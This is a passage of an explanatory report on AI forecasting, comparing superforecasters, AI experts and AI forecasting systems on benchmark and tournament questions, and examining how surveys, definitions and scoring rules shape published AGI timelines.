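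The MATH error was so large partly because of bad luck. The best score was about 7% until Google researchers published a score of 50.3% for their model Minerva on the day the question resolved. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasters had also expected a best score of only 21% by June 2023, and the best score by then was 69.6%.

Hypermind's forecasters had little reason to work hard, since the average payout was about $20 per question, and the site limited how wide some of their distributions could be. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Neither problem applied to Samotsvety, but the 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

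In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June, along with his reasons. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that he did much better. His forecast was slightly too high for MATH, where the actual score of 69.6% fell at his 41st percentile, and slightly too low for MMLU, where the score of 86.4% fell at his 66th. The Metaculus community did a little better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5% in mid-July, although they had an extra month to revise it.

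His reasons were fairly accurate too. He had listed several ways that MATH scores could rise and guessed that together they would add about 14 points. The actual gain was about 19, and most of the improvements he listed occurred. He forgot that newer models would train on more data and could be worse than older ones in some respects.

Steinhardt also ranked the AI experts above the superforecasters in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. His ranking was provisional because he was writing in 2023 and the forecasts were for 2024 scores, so he used the latest Metaculus forecast in place of the outcome. It gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. Both figures should have been about 5%, so both groups looked overconfident.

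The experts' result surprised him, because a year earlier he had thought that AI researchers underestimated progress even more than Hypermind's forecasters did. He suggests that the experts who volunteer forecasts may be better than average, and that people think harder about a formal forecast than about a casual remark. Everyone also had an easier task in the second year, because after Minerva, forecasters knew that a score could jump by 43 points at once, and they could start from 50% instead of 7%.

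### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

The tournament's 169 participants answered 172 questions between June and October 2022, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gave the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
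|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Mean | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, these are presumably the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one.

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, the experts' probability of all four happening would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. But a single belief that language models would improve quickly could account for all four answers. The results would then count as roughly one, to which the experts gave about three times the superforecasters' probability.

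Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

AI experts may have forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters because they understood AI better, or because specialists are generally optimistic about their own field and optimism happened to be more accurate for AI. Climate experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about hydrogen and carbon capture, but there their forecasts were less accurate. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost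 $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Neither group's typical member beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, and both algorithms do well on such questions. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend algorithm.

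The institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy correlated with their views about long-run dangers, such as the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the accuracy scores don't help a reader decide whose estimate of the danger to believe. Skill and long-run views could still be related, because 38 questions measure an individual's skill poorly, and a noisy measure pulls any correlation towards zero.

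More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Why skill at geopolitics may not carry over

Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions. A good way to answer such questions is to find out how often similar events have happened, then adjust a little for the details of the case. If two rival countries have fought in three of the past 60 years, 5% is a sensible first estimate for next year, and most news should change it only slightly.

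Forecasting from history works when next year resembles the past. On the MATH benchmark in 2021, forecasters had little history to use, and it suggested slow progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggests that reasoning from a big idea, which usually fails, may work for AI. Here the idea is scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power and data. A forecaster who believed in scaling laws had a reason to expect large gains before any appeared in the scores.

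Some forecasting specialists have another explanation, according to the same essay. Even well-calibrated forecasters are sometimes wrong, and since AI capabilities rise together, the misses from 2022 to 2026 may amount to a single unlucky error. If so, forecasters shouldn't expect their next forecasts to be too low. This is hard to refute with so few independent outcomes, but the misses have continued. In early summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, that year. OpenAI has since claimed a result on one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

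Forecasting from past rates may still work for many questions about AI. Benchmark scores and company revenues have moved fast, but legislatures and diplomats haven't. None of the Newcomer players' ten dramatic events, which included a binding AI treaty, happened. A superforecaster's caution would have produced better forecasts of those events than an expert's enthusiasm.

Superforecasters may also have learned from their mistakes. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters expected slightly longer time horizons than its experts did, and expected models to reach an eight-hour horizon two years sooner. The experts' advantage from 2022 is therefore weak evidence of which group will do better on questions written today.

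### How ForecastBench compares AI systems with people

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which AI systems assign probabilities to future events. No model can have been trained on the answers, because they don't exist yet.

The test has two kinds of questions. Software generates "dataset questions" by filling in templates with data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. "Market questions" come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a forecasting site run by RAND. In the main tournament, developers may add search tools, train their models further or combine several models. A system appears on the tournament leaderboard 50 days after submission. A preliminary leaderboard usually ranks it after about ten days, using only dataset questions.

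The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so today's systems face different ones. The institute compares the systems with the superforecasters using Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty. As a rough illustration, suppose an old model averages 0.15 on the 2024 questions and 0.20 on new ones. The new questions appear harder by 0.05, so if a new system scores 0.13 on them, its score is adjusted to 0.08. But the old model may have done worse only because its knowledge was out of date. In that case the new questions weren't harder, and the adjustment overstates the new system's accuracy by 0.05.

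In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, the best of them, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

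If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure was between 14% and 16%. These results are compatible with parity but don't prove it, because a test with too little data can miss a real difference. The institute calls parity "likely" and notes that the results fit it better than AI superiority.

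In July, Cassi's system became the first identified system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. This is more interesting than AI systems matching superforecasters on dataset questions, which had happened in May. Dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and computing base rates, which computers do quickly, while market questions more often involve one-off events.

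### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its criticisms are worth taking seriously. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news arrives. The institute concedes that its comparison with 2024 grows less reliable with time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn. Good Judgment replies that forecasts from another round of the same kind would go out of date in the same way.

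The superforecasters would probably have been more accurate if they had discussed the questions and updated their forecasts. However, ForecastBench compares AI systems with the superforecasters' median forecast, which is usually much more accurate than one person's. Cassi's system also combines several models, so the test compares one kind of group with another, though only the AI systems could gather fresh information on the new questions.

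Good Judgment also argues that the questions favour machines. Its earlier post, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, points out that the questions resolved so far tend to have short horizons and plenty of data, while longer-range questions that need more judgement are still open. The company argues that even some market questions are about data series, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Another market question was whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup.

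The point about short horizons is strong, and nobody can answer it until the longer questions resolve. The point about data is weaker for the football question. Anyone can look up the result in a sports database afterwards, but a forecaster still has to judge two ageing players' fitness and their teams' chances.

A more awkward problem is that a system can score well by copying an accurate market's prices. *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Trading profits are some evidence that the best systems do more than copy, because nobody can make steady money by agreeing with the market. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one of the developers of Preseen, another forecasting system, turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi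 in seven months. But traders who make money are more likely to be in the news than those who lose it, so this result may not be typical.

Good Judgment prefers a test by the Financial Times on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. By the company's account, the AI system only matched the market, relied heavily on market prices and did worse than superforecasters. Before the September 2025 decision, for example, the superforecasters put 100% on a rate cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI had been below 90%. They were right, but a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of 0.0064 instead of zero, and a single mistake at 100% would have cancelled more than 150 such gains. The sample is also small, since the Fed meets only eight times a year, and it covers only one subject.

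Some of the superforecasters raised the problem of repeated attempts when the institute surveyed them. ForecastBench tests many systems every two weeks, so one may rank first by luck. If 20 slightly worse systems each had an independent 10% chance of beating the superforecasters, the chance that at least one would do so is 88%. By July, 17 submissions ranked ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which is harder to attribute to luck. But many of them probably use the same few underlying models, and that leaderboard covers only dataset questions.

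### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

Metaculus compares AI systems with current human forecasters more directly, by giving both the same new questions. In July 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found that the best models still fell short of Metaculus' top forecasters. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* shows that the gap has since narrowed.

In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the site faced the ten best bots on 99 questions. Metaculus chose the bots by their scores on other questions, so that luck on these 99 wouldn't affect the selection. The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it as a team. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots.

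The score for each question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the professionals, respectively, gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
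| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

On a yes-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −1.25 means about 1% less. The improvement between the last two seasons is about four standard errors, so luck is unlikely to explain it. Part of the change could come from the questions, which differ each season. The two teams' scores varied much less from question to question in 2026, and good forecasters may have had little to disagree about on some of those questions.

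Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and two bots narrowly beat the tenth. The professional team also did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by a larger margin. The bots did best on numerical questions, where they beat the professionals, and worst on multiple-choice questions. There were only nine multiple-choice questions, so this breakdown is weak evidence.

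In the spring Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, people took the first two places and Preseen's AI system came third. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. His system beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

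The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins. It also doesn't test forecasts over years, and its human entrants may not be the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written during the summer by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. He still thinks AI systems are now close to skilled people, a year after writing that they couldn't compete. Good human forecasters also use AI for research, so some of the people in these contests have AI assistance.

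The rise of AI forecasters seems to have surprised forecasters too. In early July, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. These forecasts could still prove right, since matching the superforecasters is not the same as beating them, but the experts' date already looks late. Also in February 2026, Metaculus (2026) extended the trend in its own results and projected that AI models would pass its professionals by mid-2027.

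### AI systems on questions about AI

A system can match superforecasters on elections and share prices and still misjudge AI in the same way they do. Metaculus's spring tournament included questions about the AI industry, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. But Metaculus reports results by question type rather than by subject, so the AI questions have no separate score.

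A breakdown by subject would show little anyway. If ten of the 99 questions were about AI and scores varied on them as much as on the rest, the 95% interval for those ten would extend about 13 points on either side of the average. That is too wide to distinguish a bot team that matched the professionals from one that trailed them by 11.3 points, as the bots did in the third quarter of 2024.

AI Digest has begun to build a track record of forecasts only about AI. In December 2025 it asked a group of AI agents to spend a week forecasting AI's abilities and effects, and to include at least some predictions that would resolve within 12 months. Each agent wrote between 11 and 37 predictions, according to *Forecast the abilities and effects of AI* (2025). The organisers promised to resolve them all, but the page gives no scores yet.

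Users can't easily correct for a blind spot by changing the instructions. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that a system asked to assume rapid AI progress raises its numbers on every AI question without working out what rapid progress would imply. By contrast, the standard instructions for Metaculus' own bots include a reminder that good forecasters favour the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". That is sensible advice for a tournament in which 67% of yes-no questions resolved "no", but it could make forecasts of benchmark scores too low.

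Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One answered 1% and the other 2.2%. He remained hopeful, partly because AI experts had outperformed superforecasters on AI in the past, though he admitted that it looked bad to reject the systems the first time their forecasts contradicted his views. But the experts did better on benchmarks and a mathematics contest, while a treaty depends on two governments. On questions like that, low forecasts based on past rates have usually been right.

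## How does a panel put a date on AGI?

A panel's date for AGI depends on what its organisers count as AGI, how they word the question and how they combine the answers. The main median forecasts published in 2026 range from September 2027 to 2098. Some of that range comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but much of it comes from people answering different questions. Organisers also need a way to reward careful answers that nobody may be able to score for decades.

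### The current dates

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Metaculus runs two AGI questions, one much stricter than the other. Published AI researchers have answered a series of surveys since 2016, including AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). AI Impacts published a newer round in September 2026, and Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the main results.

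People often quote a fourth set of dates beside these, but it is for something narrower than AGI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | When asked, and how many | Median |
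|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panelists agree that AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | April–May 2026; at least 264 experts and superforecasters | 2050 |
| Same survey, superforecasters | Same | Same | Same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a short list of tests, including a maths exam and an Atari game | None | October 2026; about 1,800 | September 2027 |
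| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | None | October 2026; about 1,900 | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, all tasks | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Science continues undisrupted | December 2024; 1,580 in the whole survey | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, all occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | None | Same | 2098 |
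| AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | See below | April 2026; one person | Mid-2028 |

AI Impacts surveyed its respondents 21 months before it published the results, and before most of the models that later surveys took into account. It emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. That would make the dates too late if company researchers expect faster progress. Sarma and colleagues warn of the opposite bias, because people who choose AI research may be optimistic about what it can achieve.

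Metaculus' median date for general AI is November 2030, but the middle half of the probability runs from March 2028 to October 2036. For weakly general AI, the middle half begins on 23 September 2026, which had already passed when the site showed this forecast. Some users probably haven't revised old forecasts, and others may think an existing model already meets the question's rules.

The AI Futures Project gets its dates from a model, and its researchers then adjust them by judgement. Its August 2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier and included a simple version of the calculation. Kokotajlo, one of its three forecasters, estimates that AI currently makes programmers at AGI companies work twice as fast. He expects an automated coder to correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Subtracting the unaided speed of 1 from each figure gives a gain of 1 today and 19 at that milestone, which is log₂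 19, or about 4.2, doublings away. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, or until May 2028 if the count starts in August 2026.

METR measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though it thought its figures were too low. Starting from 1.2 moves the forecast date back by about a year. The date therefore depends more on whether the gain keeps doubling every few months than on today's exact speed-up.

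In the August update, the three forecasters also make clear that they now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Their earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for such delays, but some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming none. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether those dates were comparable with Metaculus's, which include the chance of a slowdown.

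### How much the definitions explain

Definitions don't account for the whole spread, because a stricter definition can get an earlier date. AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 for machines that do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. LEAP's experts gave 2050 for a system that needs to do only non-physical work and may cost up to five times as much as a person. LEAP's date also assumes that AGI comes this century, and would be even later without that assumption.

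LEAP's definition is stricter in other ways. The system must be on sale and must beat the 90th-percentile professional, and most of the panel must agree that it does. AI Impacts asked only whether somebody could build such machines. LEAP's extra requirements could add some years, but they seem unlikely to add more than a requirement to do all physical work would. More likely, the two groups expect different things or the wording affected their answers.

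Comparing one group's answers to several definitions is more informative, because the people stay roughly the same. The medians for Metaculus' two questions are just over three years apart. The stricter question requires a system to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with people trying to tell whether it is a machine. It also requires robotic skill, which the easier question doesn't.

The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament varied far more. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, written with the institute, sets out their median answers:

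| What has to happen | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes four tests, including a two-hour conversation and programming problems | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 | 45.5% by 2050, 85% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or changes the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
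| World economic output in one year is more than 15% above its previous record | 3.8% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |

Superforecasters gave about a 50% chance that a system would pass the four tests by 2060, but only a 13% chance that AI could replace human labour ten years after that. Reporting either figure alone as "superforecasters' AGI timeline" would leave out most of their view.

The figures aren't perfectly comparable. About 30 superforecasters answered the first two questions during the tournament, with rewards for accuracy. The other figures come from an unpaid survey that 78 superforecasters filled in after the tournament, and OpenAI released ChatGPT while the survey was open.

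Some answers in that survey were also inconsistent. The superforecasters' median chance of the 15% economic jump was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. A jump by 2070 is also a jump by 2100, so the probability for 2100 must be at least as high. If all 78 superforecasters had been consistent, their median would not have fallen. The experts' median fell further, from 16% by 2070 to 10% by 2100.

The word "every" in a definition can matter more than the choice between typical and excellent workers. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he gives even odds that it arrives by 2034. Suppose there are 500 non-physical occupations and AI masters 450 of them. AGI would have arrived by Alexander's definition, but LEAP's would also require AI to master the 50 hardest occupations.

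Definitions that compare AI with an ordinary skilled person get the earliest dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report, 22.3% said such a system already existed and another 24.3% expected one within two years. With so few respondents, each figure could easily be off by eight percentage points.

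Even careful organisers can blur the difference between a good professional and the best one. The definition of AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's post requires only the 90th percentile, but a footnote describes the same AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on most non-physical work.

The effect of a cost limit is harder to estimate, because none of these organisers asked the same people with and without a limit. A limit of five times the cost of labour may delay the date only a little, since the price of a given level of AI performance has tended to fall quickly.

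Some of the gap between short and long timelines may also come from confusing what AI can do with what employers use it for. Alexander gives even odds that at least ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. Someone who shares his view could answer "the 2030s" to a question about ability and "the 2040s" to a question about jobs without contradicting themselves.

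### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations was 56 years later. It should have been the same or earlier, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

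The gap also appears in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2023 round and its 2,778 respondents. The dates there were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The gap was much smaller at low probabilities, with respondents giving a 10% chance to all tasks by 2027 and to all occupations by 2037.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) offers possible explanations but no firm answer. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered several specific ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. That probably made them think about the hardest cases. Someone asked about "every task" may picture a typical task and overlook the hardest ones.

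Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap from the 2023 survey, but they describe the tasks question as one about machines that "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from an older survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. If AI Impacts had used it, the gap would be easy to explain, since most professions are easier to automate than all of them.

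So neither 2042 nor 2098 can be reported on its own as the date that AI researchers expect. The 56-year gap between them is almost three times the 19 years that the date for all tasks moved between the 2016 and 2024 rounds. Comparing dates from different years therefore requires checking first that the wording stayed the same.

Smaller changes to the question also affect the answers. AI Impacts gives some respondents a set of years and asks for probabilities, and gives others a set of probabilities and asks for years. A person with a settled view should give the same forecast either way, but in earlier rounds the answers of people who were given years tended to imply later dates. The 2022 tournament's follow-up survey suggests that people also agree with a statement more readily than they give it a high probability. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, according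 to Hadshar, while about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, a deadline only two years later. For experts the figures were 36% and 61%.

### Turning many answers into one date

Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gives only three points, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts turn these into a headline date. They fit a smooth curve through each person's points and then combine the curves, using judgement in both steps.

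Suppose Ana gives AGI a 95% chance by 2040, Ben 30% and Chloe 25%. Their average is 50%, so an analyst who averages the curves reports 2040 as the panel's date. An analyst who takes the middle answer gets 30% for 2040 and reports a later date. One very confident person can move the average a long way, while the middle answer doesn't depend on how far the others are from it.

Adamczewski pooled the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations, giving the two questions equal weight although fewer people had answered the one about occupations. He then took the median expert's probability of full automation for each year, which was 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The published headline from the same survey was a 50% chance by 2047.

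His summary also shows that the experts disagreed widely, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048. Pooling the two questions is a reasonable way to avoid choosing between them, but the result is a compromise between two wordings and doesn't answer either question as it was asked.

### Letting a later panel decide

When a forecast for 2050 comes due, people may still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. LEAP's organisers avoid having to settle this themselves by asking panelists to forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The 2022 tournament relied on the judgment of one person, Bostrom, instead.

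This turns a vague event into one that organisers can check, and the later judges will have seen how AI turned out. But a forecast then depends on the judges as well as on AI. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will take five years to admit it should answer 2045. The judges' standards may also rise as they get used to better machines. The institute has committed to running LEAP only into 2028, so it is unclear who would vote in 2050.

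LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 shows how easily people misread forecasts of this kind. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a 23% chance of this scenario, but *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out that the average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose it.

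titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart those two quantities can be. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of recognising it if it happens, and a 20% chance of reporting it if it doesn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36.

The institute instead asked for a share of the panel. Suppose the same expert expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. The institute scored answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, which is 36%. If it had used absolute error, the same belief about AI would have made her best answer the median, 20%.

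The same calculation can also turn an expert's answer back into a private probability. An expert who had those expectations of the panel and answered 23% would privately give rapid progress only about a 4% chance, while one who expected the panel to be unanimous and correct would give it 23%. The institute didn't ask panelists what they expected of their colleagues, so nobody can work out their private probabilities from the published answers.

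Some panelists also probably didn't answer the question as written. It was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. The institute now reports the 23% as a share of the panel, after an exchange with titotal and Yarrow Bouchard, who had first noticed the problem.

The institute defended the question itself, saying it could not have scored answers that gave only the chance of rapid progress, because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, gave the example of a panelist called Bob who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Asking Bob what his colleagues will say produces a useful forecast that the institute can reward for accuracy. Karger also pointed out that the paper's main findings rested on many other questions, and titotal accepted this.

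But one number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who gives a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" may trust the panel and be unsure about AI, or may think that panelists answer at random. titotal suggests asking for the probability of each scenario directly, then adding a question about the panel that organisers can score. This seems clearly better, and it takes respondents only a minute or two more.

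Bouchard raised another problem that the correction didn't fix. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while Metaculus' median date for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. A panelist who expects less progress than that still has to choose "slow" as the closest match. The average expert's 28% for "slow" therefore combines the forecasts of moderate optimists with those of people who expect AI to stall.

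LEAP avoids the main error in its AGI question by asking for the probability and date of a majority vote. The 80% figure is the probability that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI has arrived, which is not quite the same as the probability of AGI by then.

### Rewarding predictions of other forecasts

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters much sooner. Organisers ask each player to predict another skilled group's forecast, and they score the prediction as soon as that group has answered. The 2022 tournament used this method for long-run questions.

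Suppose Ana must predict the superforecasters' median probability of AGI by 2050, and her penalty is the squared distance between her number and theirs. Her best answer is whatever she expects their median to be. If she thinks they are skilled, have the same evidence and are trying to be accurate, she has no reason to expect them to be too high or too low, so her best prediction of their answer is her own best estimate of the truth. If the superforecasters are also scored on predicting the median of Ana's group, and think the same of that group, both groups do best by working out the right answer.

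The argument fails when Ana thinks she knows something that the other group has missed. If she believes the chance is 60% but expects the superforecasters to say 20%, she should write 20%, because she would expect a penalty of 0.16 for writing 60%. Reciprocal scoring therefore discourages people from reporting the unusual insights that an organiser would most want to hear. If both groups share a mistake, it also rewards them for agreeing on it.

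The superforecasters' median forecast of 2.3% for AI reaching gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad shows how large the effect could be. If the organisers had scored forecasts against that median, a player who forecast 40% would have received a penalty of 0.142, and one who copied the superforecasters would have received none. AI did reach gold level, so scoring against the actual result gives the first player a Brier score of 0.36 and the copier a worse score of 0.955.

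A player's best answer also depends on which group they are predicting. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts disagreed more about AI than about the tournament's other subjects. A player predicting the superforecasters' view of whether Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 should have answered about 20%, while a player predicting the experts' view should have answered about 45%. Either player could have scored well without forming an opinion about AI.

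A later panel is a better judge because it can see mistakes that everybody made in 2026. But players may have to wait decades for its verdict, and a prize in 2050 gives them little reason to work hard now. Reciprocal scoring rewards players quickly, though only for agreeing with people who know no more than they do. It's a sensible way to encourage careful study of the question, but a good score isn't evidence that a forecaster's AGI date is right.

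### When the forecast affects the outcome

All these methods treat AGI's arrival as independent of the people forecasting it. Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, disputes this in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast interview about the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027. She argues that well-known forecasters help bring about the future they describe, and that trying to predict AI accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes".

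Her example is venture capital, where investors hear that a technology is about to win and put so much money into it that it does. She also thinks that a smooth, detailed story makes readers feel that events will simply happen to them. In AI 2027, the fate of humanity depends on a committee's vote on whether to slow down, which gives most readers nothing to do. A friend of hers who works on AI safety found the scenario discouraging.

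Kokotajlo, its lead author, replied to her online. By Huang's account, he said the forecasters didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted they would have much influence. They planned to publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, because these would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public discussion to leaving it to a few powerful people. Huang answered that he probably underrated his influence and could have waited until the recommendations were ready. The project has since published *AI 2040: Plan A* and a post on domestic regulation.

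Eli Lifland, another of the project's forecasters, defends the scenario's level of detail in episode *50* of the AXRP podcast (2026). He says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific story produces hypotheses people can examine, even if the story is unlikely. This answers the complaint that the scenario is too precise better than it answers Huang's main objection, because a vivid story can affect investors and governments whether or not its authors consider it likely.

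Huang's interviewer raised a related worry, that forecasters would explain away a failed prediction by pointing to the general trend. The AI Futures Project grades its scenario in public, and its August update names public attention to AI as its biggest error. The update then gives an explanation that may well be true but is the kind the interviewer expected. It suggests that the project may have chosen the wrong measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year ago even though the chosen survey shows no change.

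Huang doesn't measure how much any forecast has sped up AI, and a warning could instead slow it down by persuading governments to act. Her objection applies more to a famous scenario than to a survey median of 2050 that few people outside the field have heard of. Forecasters can partly answer this objection by stating what their date assumes, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues now do. A forecast that assumes nobody slows AI down leaves people free to do so, but if they do, nobody will be able to score the date.

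## How well calibrated are AGI timelines?

No forecast of an AGI date has resolved, so the calibration of AGI timelines can't yet be measured directly. The absence of AGI in 2026 does not refute a median of 2050, and it is only weak evidence for choosing between forecasters who disagree strongly. Suppose Ana gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving this year and Ben gives it 20%. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence favours Ana by 0.97 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. After five such years, it would still favour her by less than 3 to 1.

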